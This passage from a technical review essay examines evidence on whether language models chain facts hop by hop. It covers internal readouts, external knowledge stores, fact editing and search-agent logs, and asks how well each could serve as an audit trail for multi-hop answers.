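The replacement also changed the entities in between. One loop later, the probes usually decoded the next two entities of the second chain, as expected if the model continues from the new entity.

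In another control, Massoli and colleagues swapped in a state for the same entity from a chain that had reached it by a different route. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The answer therefore depended on which entity the model had reached and hardly at all on the route.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model passes through its intermediate entities, because the experiment changes a particular step, predicts a particular answer and includes two good controls. However, the main results come from one small model trained only on chains of invented facts. They also cover only chains where the probes had read exactly as far along the chain as expected, about half of the chains at loop 4.

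### Hop by hop, or many facts at once?

These studies support two accounts of what happens inside a model. In one, the model takes the hops in order and uses each entity to find the next. In the other, it recalls many related facts in parallel and then selects an answer.

The hop-by-hop account explains why the intermediate entity usually appears first in two-hop questions and why replacing Texas with California makes the model answer Sacramento. It also explains Zhang and colleagues' result. If the model looked up the whole chain at once, it shouldn't matter so much whether the second fact had been the second hop of another chain.

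Parallel recall better explains Llama3-8B's early answers to four-hop questions and the importance of the last few tokens in GPT-J-6B. It also accounts for shortcuts. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the fact needed for the first hop.

Liu and colleagues argue that their account also covers the two-hop results, since taking the hops in order may be the most likely route. That may be true, but because their account allows entities to appear in any order, it is difficult to test by observing which order they appear in.

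The order in which information becomes readable is weak evidence for either account, because it also depends on training. In a separate test on single facts, Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to give the answer after every loop instead of only after the last. The facts then became almost fully readable after the first loop, although the final amount of readable information was about the same.

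A better test would be to repeat the ten-hop replacement experiment on four-hop questions in an ordinary language model. Replacing the second intermediate entity should lead to a specific different answer if the model takes the hops in order, but make little difference if it recalls the answer directly. The noise that Liu and colleagues used can show where important information is, but it distinguishes these two cases less clearly.

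I suspect both accounts are right about ordinary language models, for different questions. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of two hops for some types of question and little for others. An audit that tests one type of question therefore can't establish how the model answers another.

### Could internal readouts serve as an audit trail?

In Biran and colleagues' tests, Patchscopes couldn't read the intermediate entity at the end of the first hop for 25% to 54% of correct answers. A reviewer using it to check the answer 1942 would therefore often find no sign of Garcia. The model may have taken a shortcut, or it may have used Garcia in a form that Patchscopes missed.

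When Patchscopes doesn't find the intermediate entity, that can still be a useful warning of a shortcut. Pan and colleagues describe another Patchscopes study, in which models formed a representation of the intermediate entity when they actually combined two facts, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. However, if Patchscopes can miss even the final answer in up to 29% of cases, not finding the intermediate entity for one question doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

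Newer methods miss fewer intermediate results, at least on simple tasks. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They added meaningless tokens such as dots after the question, which gave the models more room to compute, and applied the logit lens to the states at those tokens.

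The correct intermediate value was among the two highest-ranked tokens in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the task and the model. When another language model interpreted the 50 highest-ranked tokens, it recovered the correct intermediate value in 82% to 94% of cases.

Even these rates would leave gaps in a longer trace. A four-hop question has three intermediate entities. If the method found each one 82% to 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all three for 55% to 83% of questions. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and names may be harder to recover than numbers when several people fit the question.

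A model can also give a wrong answer when all the intermediate values are readable. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but their total wasn't. That would help an engineer locate the error, but a reviewer can't take correct intermediate values as a sign that the model combined them.

The result also depends on the tool. In Massoli and colleagues' test on single facts, the standard logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate states, did worse than random guessing after the first loop in all eight ordinary set-ups they compared. A trained version of the lens recovered useful information from the first loop in some of the same models. A reviewer who used only the standard lens might conclude that the model hadn't started to retrieve the fact.

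The amount of computation these methods need varies just as widely. The logit lens takes one extra calculation for each hidden state, so an engineer could run it on every answer. Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues used it, copies the state from every layer into every layer of the second prompt and generates three continuations each time. Looking for one entity at one token therefore means generating 3,072 short texts for a model with 32 layers, and 19,200 for LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80.

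Probes take little compute to run once trained, but Massoli and colleagues needed a separate one for each loop, layer, hop and token position. Training them all was feasible because they knew every chain and the model had only 200 entities. It isn't practical for a general-purpose model, which can receive questions about millions of entities.

None of these readouts shows that the answer depends on the entity, so an audit trail would also need a replacement test. To test the answer 1942, an engineer would need a suitable second question about another singer, at least one more run of the model, and further runs for the controls. All of this requires access to the model's weights.

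For now, internal readouts are better suited to testing a model before release than to documenting each answer. A developer could run replacement tests on a sample of each type of question and record the types where replacing the intermediate entity changes the answer to match. For those types, there would be at least some evidence to support using a readout that takes little compute on each live answer. For other types, a reviewer who saw "Garcia" in the log would still not know whether the model had used him to reach 1942.

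## What shows that a separate knowledge store is used?

Facts in a language model's weights are hard to change one at a time, which limits what an engineer can test. Some systems attach a separate store to the model, such as a knowledge graph, a memory of facts or a large lookup table. An engineer can empty the store or change a single entry and see whether the answers change.

Suppose a model has a memory with an entry for Jerry Garcia's birth year, and the model correctly says what year the Grateful Dead's lead singer was born. The table lists four observations that could suggest the model used the memory, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

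| Observation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The model answers more questions with the memory than a similar model does without it | The extra parameters helped, or training with a memory improved the rest of the model |
| The model gives Garcia's entry the most weight | Later layers ignored what the entry returned |
| The model fails when the engineer removes the memory | The rest of the model received an input that it never met in training |
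| The engineer changes 1942 to 1952 in Garcia's entry, and the answer becomes 1952 | The model repeats any year it receives, whoever the question is about |

The engineer can check the last explanation by asking about a singer from another band, whose birth year should stay the same.

### A better score with a memory

On ComplexWebQuestions, Sun and colleagues got a score of 18.5 from OPQL's memory alone and 40.7 from OPQL-LM, which adds a language model. These scores don't support crediting the memory with 18.5 of the 40.7 points and the language model with the other 22.2.

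More than half of OPQL-LM's correct answers were to questions that the memory alone got wrong, but the language model may have supplied only some of the facts needed for those answers. For example, if the memory had Garcia's birth year but not the name of the band's singer, the language model could have supplied "Garcia" and the memory could have supplied "1942".

The memory may also have added less than 18.5 points, because the language model may have known many of the same answers. EaE, a related language model with no memory of entity pairs, scored 31.3. If EaE is a fair stand-in for OPQL-LM without its memory, the memory added a net 9.4 points, though it could have corrected more answers than that and made other correct answers wrong. OPQL-LM led T5 by only 2 points. A better comparison would be OPQL-LM with an empty memory.

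The memory's coverage also limited complete chains to at most 10% of the benchmark's questions. About 45% of the questions chain two facts, and the memory contained both hops for 22.1% of these. The rest of the memory's 18.5 points must have come from incomplete chains or from other kinds of question. Another 45% of the questions ask for an entity that meets two conditions, such as a singer who was in the Grateful Dead and was born in 1947.

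Sun and colleagues don't report OPQL-LM's score on chained questions separately. If that score was also 40.7, nearly half of the correct answers to these questions needed at least one fact that was outside the memory and so could not appear in a list of OPQL-LM's lookups.

One experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the retrieved vectors strongly affected OPQL-LM's answers. The key for the model's "null" entry normally depends on the entity in the question. When they used the same null key for every entity, the score on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 40.7 to 19.3. EaE scored 31.3 without this memory, so the retrieved vectors were probably overriding predictions that would have been correct.

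Adding entries to the memory didn't require pretraining the language model again, but it raised OPQL-LM's score on the simpler WebQuestionsSP benchmark by only 1.8 points. With the larger memory, OPQL found a relevant entry for 62.2% of the questions that had one, down from 85.4%. The share of all questions for which it found one therefore rose only from 46.6% to 51.6%.

OPQL-LM gained even less than those 5 points, probably because the language model already knew some of the new facts. On ComplexWebQuestions, its score rose by 0.4. A separate score for the questions the new entries covered would have been more informative, because those answers should change.

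### A knowledge graph full of wrong facts

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether models that do better with a knowledge graph need its facts to be right. They trained each model with the correct graph and froze it so that it couldn't adapt. Then they altered every fact in the graph and tested the model again.

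Half of the tests used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and took their graph from ConceptNet, which contains facts such as (child, at location, classroom). To score an answer choice, the model combines two vectors. BERT computes one from the text of the question and answer. A graph network, either RN or MHGRN, computes the other from the facts that connect the entities in that text. Both networks use attention to weight the paths between entities, so the model can show the path with the highest weight as an explanation.

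Raman and colleagues altered the graph in five ways:

- **Swapping relations:** random pairs of facts exchange their relations.
- **Replacing relations:** each fact gets the relation that a scoring model rates least plausible for its two entities.
- **Rewiring:** each fact gets a new second entity that had no link to the first.
- **Deletion:** only ten facts remain in the whole graph.
- **Learned replacement:** a program trained by reinforcement learning picks implausible relations that keep the model's answers right.

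As a further check, they replaced the graph vector with zeros. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Correct graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Swapped relations | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Replaced relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
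| Rewired facts | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the models were about as accurate with ten facts as with the whole graph, so access to correct facts can't explain their lead over the model without a graph. Even when zeros replaced the graph vector, RN kept 58% of its lead and MHGRN kept 73%. Training with a graph may have improved the part of the model that reads the text.

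On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple changes removed the benefit of the graph, while the learned replacement preserved about half of it. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models don't use the graph as a person would, because they could do well with facts that make little sense. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the graph. If they had, the random swaps would have been harmless. The program's reward depended on the model's accuracy, so the program could search for wrong relations that happened to push the model towards the right answers.

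The other tests used recommendation systems, which predict what a user will like from a graph of facts about music or films. The score is AUC, the percentage of cases in which the system ranks an item the user chose above one they didn't, so random guessing scores 50. This time, the extra check gave every item random neighbours in the graph.

| | Last.FM, KGCN | Last.FM, RippleNet | MovieLens, KGCN | MovieLens, RippleNet |
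|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 50.8 | 50.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Correct graph | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Swapped relations | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Replaced relations | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Rewired facts | 56.0 | 53.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.0 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Learned replacement | 56.0 | 56.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Random neighbours | 55.9 | 51.0 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

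A deletion test can misleadingly suggest that a model relies on particular facts. Deleting the facts from KGCN removed all the benefit of the graph, but the model did almost as well with random neighbours as with the right ones, so it needed some neighbours but hardly depended on which. RippleNet did need the right connections, but the relations on them made almost no difference.

Raman and colleagues also had three people rate MHGRN's explanations for samples of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. They rated the top path for each answer choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the correct graph scored about 0.36 for making sense on both datasets. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA.

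With the learned replacement, the score for making sense hardly changed on CommonsenseQA but fell to 0.20 on OpenBookQA, where the model's accuracy dropped by only 0.3 points. In one example, the link from "print" to "handwritten" changed from "antonym" to "not desires". The raters agreed with each other only slightly, and their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, the deletion result is stronger evidence against the explanations, because deleting nearly all of the model's paths did not reduce its accuracy.

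None of these tasks requires a model to follow a chain of facts to an entity. A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question from its text alone, and no fact in a recommendation graph states what a user will like. Cohen and colleagues' soft hops, by contrast, can only get the answer from the graph. If an engineer changed Garcia's birth year to 1952 in the graph, the matrix multiplication would move his weight to 1952. Raman and colleagues' results are more relevant to systems like OPQL-LM, which have another way to reach the answer.

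### Keeping facts out of the weights

An engineer can try to close off that other route by preventing the model from memorising facts during training. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) does this with a design also known as Limited Memory Language Models.

Before training, a separate language model adds database lookups to the training text. In a sentence about Garcia's birth, the lookup would contain his name and the relation "birth year", followed by the returned value, 1942. The training loss excludes the returned value, so the model being trained is not directly taught to predict it. It learns to write the query and then use the value in the sentence.

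Zhao and colleagues built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia and trained several small models. The table shows the results for one with 382 million parameters. FactScore is the percentage of claims in biographies written by the model that a trusted source supports, and T-REx tests whether the model can fill in the missing fact in a statement.

| | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model of the same size | 14.0 | 52.0 |
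| New model with its database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| New model without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 |

Without its database, the new model did much worse than the ordinary one on T-REx, which suggests that it had stored fewer facts in its weights. But it still kept two thirds of its score. Some answers may be easy to guess from the sentence, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

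The FactScore results are harder to interpret. Removing the database lowered the new model's score from 31.9 to 12.8, just below that of the ordinary model, which could memorise everything. This shows that the database caused the improvement, but not that the new model had stored fewer facts than usual.

Deleting particular entries gave better evidence. Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors, so the model couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. They deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test then couldn't distinguish the model's answers on the deleted material from those of a model that had never learned it. Its answers about the other authors were no worse, whereas general damage would have affected those too.

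These results cover single facts, because multi-hop reasoning is outside the design's current scope according to the paper. In principle, the model could look up the Grateful Dead's lead singer, write Garcia's name and then look up his birth year, leaving a readable query for each lookup. A trace should also include the database entry matched to each query, since the search accepts approximate matches and could return a fact about a different relation.

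### Removing a memory layer

Engram, the design from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, puts a large table of vectors inside a language model. At each position, it uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers and retrieves those rows. It then multiplies the retrieved vector by a gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the vector fits the context, and adds the result to the model's hidden state.

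Engram's gates often opened at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "Princess of Wales". This shows where Engram added information, but not what the model did with it.

To test whether a trained model relied on Engram, the researchers suppressed Engram's output. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest loss on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. The reading tests are a rough control because general damage to the model should have lowered those scores too, although recalling a fact may be more sensitive to damage than finding it in a passage. The researchers also warn that the model had never run without Engram during training.

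Engram appears to matter much less when the model is compared with one of the same total size trained without it. The model without Engram scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, and the one with Engram scored 50.7. Training with the table therefore added 1.9 points, while removing it afterwards lowered the score by 71%. Both results make sense if the model without Engram learned the same facts but stored them elsewhere. The removal test shows where the Engram model stores its facts, but not that it needed a separate table to learn them.

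The removal results don't cover chains of stored facts. In the paper's closest test, a model has to trace a variable through several assignments in a long text, but that chain is in the prompt rather than in Engram's table. Accuracy on this test was 77.0% without Engram and 89.0% with it.

Engram can only look up words that are already in the text, which also limits how it could help with a chain. If a question asks when the Grateful Dead's lead singer was born, Engram can look up "Grateful Dead" but not "Jerry Garcia". Unless the model writes Garcia's name first, his birth year has to come from the rest of the weights or from whatever Engram stores under the words of the question. If removing Engram spoiled the answer, the removal might have disrupted only the first hop.

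Product-key memories don't have this limit, because they compute their queries from the model's hidden state. Once the state encoded Garcia, the model could look him up without writing his name. But if the model can get the same information another way, training may leave the memory unused.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* describes a clear case. Its memory has 262,144 slots, and the model updates them as it reads. Write v̂ for the vector it retrieves and v for one computed directly from the hidden state. The memory layer combines them with a gate g:

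o = g · v̂ + (1 − g) · v

In models with full attention, which can already look back at all of the text they are given, the gate g was usually close to zero. Models whose attention was limited to the last 512 tokens for most of training used the memory more. A gate near zero is good evidence that a model isn't using its memory, because it multiplies the memory's output by almost nothing. An open gate is weaker evidence that the model is using its memory, since later layers can still ignore the result.

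The same paper tested recall by hiding random codes in a long text and asking for one of them. For models without full attention, reading the text twice provided another opportunity to store the codes in memory, and in many cases raised accuracy from under 10% to over 50%. The codes were random, so the models couldn't have learned them beforehand, but each question needed only one stored item.

### Changing one fact in a chain

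A chain allows a more demanding test than a single fact. Suppose an engineer changes the Grateful Dead's lead singer to Bob Weir in the knowledge store. When asked for the birth year of the band's lead singer, the model should then answer 1947 instead of 1942, even though the engineer hasn't changed any birth years. A model that had learned a direct link from the band to 1942 would fail the test because it would still answer 1942.

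MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) tests this kind of change in language models. After its weights were edited, a model usually gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but it often failed to use that fact as a step in answering a longer question.

Many of these edits treat a layer of the model as a key-value memory. Write k for the vector that the layer receives when the model reads the name of the subject, such as "Grateful Dead". To add a change δ to the layer's output for that subject, the edit changes the layer's weight matrix W by

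ΔW = δuᵀ / (kᵀu)

where u is a vector calculated from k so that the edit has little effect on ordinary text. Multiplying by k gives ΔW k = δ, exactly the change that the engineer wanted.

This formula suggests why the edits can fail in a chain. An edit to Garcia's birth year takes effect when the layer receives Garcia's vector k, which normally happens when his name is in the text, but the two-hop question doesn't contain his name. If the model identifies the singer as Garcia only in a later layer, the computation has already passed the edited layer. Biran and colleagues suggested a similar reason for failures on unedited facts.

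Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, which stores new facts as text instead of editing the model's weights. A language model splits the question into steps and gives a tentative answer to the first one. MeLLo retrieves the stored fact closest to that step, and the model revises its answer if the two conflict. The model then uses the resulting answer in the next step. With the new fact about Weir, the second step would be to find Weir's birth year, and the trace would include both the original answer and the correction. MeLLo worked much better on multi-hop questions than editing the weights.

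In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) compared edits and text notes on 600 multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They supplied only the changed facts, so the model had to get the others from its weights. The table shows how often the model gave the new correct answer and how often the old one.

| What the model received | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| No changed facts | 2.8% | 27.5% |
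| Edits to its weights | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Text notes | 69.0% | 6.5% |
| Both | 76.8% | 3.2% |
| Full TASK method | 76.5% | 3.0% |

The edits alone roughly halved the number of old answers but rarely produced the new one, so they mostly broke the chain without redirecting it. An auditor who checked only whether the old answer disappeared would have overestimated how well they worked. On CounterFact, a set of single facts, the same kind of edit produced the new answer for 95.3% of questions in their standard wording and 79.7% of reworded ones. So failure to edit the individual facts is unlikely to explain the poor results on MQuAKE.

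The text notes redirected most of the answers, which is strong evidence that the model used them as steps. Combining the notes with the edits redirected more answers, although the edits alone had little effect.

The full TASK method also adds two kinds of vector to the model's hidden states, one to encourage it to use relevant notes and the other to encourage it to ignore irrelevant ones. The vectors made no difference on the multi-hop questions. When Zhao and Wu used both kinds with the notes, accuracy fell to 62.2%. The method treated notes about intermediate entities as irrelevant because the question didn't name them, so their final version for multi-hop questions uses only the vectors that encourage the use of notes. The full method beat notes alone by 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 11.8).

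These multi-hop results come from one fairly small model, and they lack a control for the model repeating whatever the note contains. A control matters because, in Zhao and Wu's tests on CounterFact, the model with a note in its prompt gave the new answer to 88.2% of reworded questions about the right subject, but also to 39.2% of questions about other subjects with the same relation. If a note gave Garcia's birth year as 1952, such a model might also give 1952 as Mark Lindsay's.

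Edits to the weights caused this mistake in 2.8% of cases, but adding notes raised that to 52.7%. Notes with the steering vectors brought it down to 7.5%. A changed answer therefore shows that the new fact had an effect, but the engineer must also ask about other people to show that the model connected the fact to Garcia.

### Swapping one memory for another

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used a much better-controlled replacement to study hybrid language models. These models combine attention layers, which can access every earlier token, with recurrent layers, which compress the text so far into a fixed-size memory. In the models they tested, several recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, where the model can no longer access the earlier text and has only the memory.

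The test used short stories with 17 facts. In one, a ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall. The model has to say where the ball is, so Alice is the intermediate entity.

Just before the model answered, Kale and colleagues replaced the memories in its final recurrent layers with those from another prompt. They prepared two versions of that prompt. Both asked about Carol's cup, so the answer to both was the hall. The only difference was that the second version put Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. The researchers then compared the model's answers with each memory in place:

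- If the model looks up Alice in the memory, the second version should make "kitchen" more likely.
- If it copies the other prompt's answer, both versions should favour "hall".
- If it ignores the memory, the two versions should give the same result.

Four of the seven hybrids looked up Alice. The second version raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H and appeared there in all 200 stories. As a control, the researchers swapped two places irrelevant to the question, which changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06.

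Another test rearranged the facts to check whether the model's lookup depended on Alice's name or just on the position of her fact in the list. In both models tested, the answer mostly followed Alice. The question doesn't mention her, so the model must have derived her name and then used it for the lookup.

The effect was usually too small to change the model's top answer, so an auditor who looked only at that answer would have missed most of it. The top answer rarely changed because the last attention layer had already given "garden" a large lead. If "garden" was 20 times as likely as "kitchen" before the swap, a factor of 2.7 would still leave it about 7 times as likely. When the researchers skipped that attention layer's final update, the share of stories in which the swap changed the top answer to "kitchen" rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and by between 1.4 and 11 points in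 the other three models.

The results also varied in ways that the models' designs don't explain. One of the four was a smaller model made from a larger one that showed no effect. Nemotron-H showed the effect when the answers were places but not when they were numbers. Results from one model or one kind of question may therefore not apply to another.

The memories in this experiment held facts the model had just read, not facts it had learned in training. But an engineer could use the same design on a lasting store such as OPQL's memory, by swapping Garcia's birth year with that of a singer from another band who was born in a different year. The model should then answer the question about the Grateful Dead's lead singer with the other singer's year. Swapping the birth years of two unrelated singers should leave the answer at 1942.

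## Can a language model's search steps serve as an audit trail?

A language model with a search tool can write out each hop in ordinary text. If someone asks when the lead singer of the Grateful Dead was born, the model writes a sub-question about who the singer was, and a search engine returns passages. The model then writes an intermediate answer, "Jerry Garcia", uses the name in its next sub-question, and continues until it can give a final answer. A reviewer can read all of this text, unlike a hidden state or a memory vector.

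Self-Ask, an early version of this loop, needs only a prompt. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which GPT-4.1-mini at each step either writes a sub-question, used to retrieve three more passages, or gives its final answer. Search agents learn the loop through reinforcement learning. Search-R1, for example, is rewarded for a correct final answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Search-R1's output as a series of labelled blocks for reasoning, search queries, retrieved text and the answer.

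Other systems search a knowledge graph. In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), a language model chooses which relations to follow from the current entities, keeps the most promising paths, and decides after each step whether it has enough information to answer. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the model first writes a plan, such as "lead singer, then birth year", and the system retrieves the paths that fit. The retrieved facts are in the graph, but the language model still writes the answer and, unlike a database engine running a SPARQL query, can do so without using those facts.

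### Facts about the system and the model's own account

A search log mixes entries that software recorded with explanations that the model wrote.

| Log entry | Fact about the system | Known only from the model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The text that the model sent | Why it searched for that |
| Passage or graph fact | What the search returned | Whether the model used it |
| Opened page | Whether the model requested the full page | What it took from the page |
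| Intermediate answer | That the model wrote "Jerry Garcia" at this point | Where it got the name |
| Written reasoning | The wording | Whether these considerations decided the answer |
| Citation | The source that the model attached | Whether the answer came from that source |

The order of the entries gives some evidence about what caused what. If the model writes "Jerry Garcia" and then searches for "Jerry Garcia birth year", the name affected which passages the search returned. But the name may not have affected the final answer, because the model could have already known the year.

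### RESIN's unused answers

In some systems, a recorded step can't affect the final answer. *RESIN* (Meng, Parekh and Han, 2026) describes one such system, built for questions that need several chains of evidence. A planner first splits the question into at most four sub-questions. The system retrieves ten short records for each one, and these records link back to their source passages. A language model also answers each sub-question, and the system logs these answers.

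RESIN collects the linked passages and selects some of them, usually from no more than two articles. The model that writes the final answer receives only the original question and these passages. Meng and colleagues state that this model does not receive the plan or the intermediate answers, which the system records but does not use.

Suppose RESIN's log lists Mark Lindsay as the Grateful Dead's singer, but the final model reads the right passages and answers 1942. The logged mistake had no effect on the answer. If the final answer is wrong, a reviewer who finds a mistake in an intermediate answer still hasn't found the cause. At most, the mistake suggests that the final model may have misread the same passage.

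Meng and colleagues have a good reason to leave out intermediate answers. In their example, somebody wants to get to work within 40 minutes for at most $10. The bus costs $4 and takes 45 minutes including the walk, while the metro costs $8 and takes 30. Concluding early that the bus is cheaper could mislead a model that hadn't yet compared the times. Leaving out the intermediate answers prevents this, but it also removes them from the audit trail.

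The sub-questions and retrieved records matter because they determine which passages are available. But the most important entry to log is the final selection of passages, since that is all the evidence the last model receives. RESIN also writes all its sub-questions before it searches, so the second search can't use a name found by the first. If the planner can't identify the singer as Garcia beforehand, it can't use his name in the sub-question about his birth year. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the system miss an intermediate entity.

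### Searches that stop asking

A required passage may be missing from a log because the search engine could not find it or because the model never searched for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass. A model may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though the passages about Douglass were available.

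To test how often this happens, Wei and colleagues gave a search agent a checklist of open sub-questions. The agent had to keep searching until it had dealt with every item or run out of searches. They kept the search engine, the text collection and the language model (GPT-4o-mini) the same. If the agent with the checklist found a passage that the original agent had missed, the search engine must have been able to retrieve it. A failure by both agents didn't show that the passage was impossible to retrieve, because another query might have worked.

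They ran both agents on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with two different retrievers:

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers classed as missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First retriever, no checklist | 551 | 382 |
| First retriever, checklist | 533 | 234 |
| Second retriever, no checklist | 577 | 383 |
| Second retriever, checklist | 572 | 274 |

Missing evidence became much less common, but the total number of wrong answers hardly changed. The paper also reports 50.2% accuracy for the checklist with the first retriever, but the 533 wrong answers in its failure analysis imply 46.7%.

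The table probably exaggerates how much evidence the checklist recovered. If the agent ticked off a sub-question while the passage needed to answer it was still missing, Wei and colleagues classed the failure as a reasoning error. The original agent had no checklist, so they generally classed the same failure as missing evidence. They classed answers in which the agent gave up separately, whether or not a passage was missing.

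With the first retriever, these two classes together grew by about 120 cases, while cases of missing evidence fell by 148. Some of the 120 may still have lacked a passage, so relabeling could account for much of the apparent recovery. With the second retriever, accuracy on another benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, rose from 55.2% to 68.3%, which is better evidence that the checklist helped.

### Passages that lack the fact

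A search log can include the right passage but lack the fact needed for a hop. Mo and colleagues ran their Self-Ask system on 2,417 MuSiQue questions and used a judge model to check, for each hop, whether the passages retrieved so far contained the answer to the sub-question. They did for 49.1% of the 6,404 hops. The rate fell from 68.5% for the first hop to 18.5% for the fourth, because later searches depend on names that earlier searches have to find.

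In the paper's main count, 27.3% of hops had the right passage but lacked the needed fact. That share fell to about 9% (598 hops) when Mo and colleagues required the supporting passage for that particular hop. The lower figure fits another of their results, in which the presence of the supporting passage alone correctly predicted the judge's verdict 83.4% of the time. If 27.3% of hops had their own passage but not the fact, that prediction could have been right at most 72.7% of the time.

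Searching the log for the expected answer isn't a reliable check either. The right intermediate answer appeared in the retrieved text for 59.8% of hops, about 11 points more than the judge accepted. When the expected answer is a birth year, for example, a passage may contain "1942" only because a drummer moved house that year.

The system often got the right answer even when a fact seemed to be missing. Mo and colleagues trained a smaller model to flag hops that lacked their fact, and its labels matched the judge's 79.4% of the time. On the 868 questions with one flagged hop, the system answered correctly 52.9% of the time. Some of those flags were mistakes. In other cases, the system had probably already learned the missing fact or used a shortcut, so the log of its searches would lack the decisive fact.

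### Answers from search snippets

Web search creates another gap, because a model can answer from the snippets on the results page without opening any of the pages. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models' training data ended. In one test from August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that he was, citing PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

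With its normal web search, Luna relied on snippets alone in 53.6% of cases where it searched. When Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same fixed search results, the share of searches that ended without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%.

Across all seven models, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened and cited one. Part of this difference comes from differences between the models, because the least accurate one, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often.

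Walters and colleagues found stronger evidence that reading the page matters when they put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma-4-31B accepted none of the outdated claims, down from 14 of 50 when it had to find the page itself. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16, so it sometimes gave the old answer even when the new one was in the prompt. When the researchers applied the logit lens to such failures, the new answer often ranked above the old one in some of Qwen3-8B's upper layers, but the old one ranked higher near the final layer.

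These were questions about single facts. In a multi-hop question, an outdated intermediate entity would also misdirect every later search. A log of the pages the model opened can't prove that it read them properly, but an unopened page is a clear warning.

### Removing a passage

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, tested interventions on a simple system that searches once and gives the model the top five passages. The model returns an answer, its confidence and a list of the passages it used. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

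| | HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| One removed | 28.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| One replaced | 27.0 | 37.0 | 49.0 |
| One duplicated | 58.5 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

With no passages, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so removing one passage lowered its accuracy nearly as much as removing all five.

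But where possible, Jain and Vedam chose a passage that the model listed as used and that the benchmark marks as supporting evidence, so the drop measures the effect of removing a passage that was likely to matter. They didn't test removing an unimportant passage, which would be the natural control.

The paper reports that removing a passage changed the trace a lot, with a score of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of this score depends on changes to the model's list of the passages it used. A deleted passage can't stay on that list, so deleting one the model had listed raises the score even if nothing else changes.

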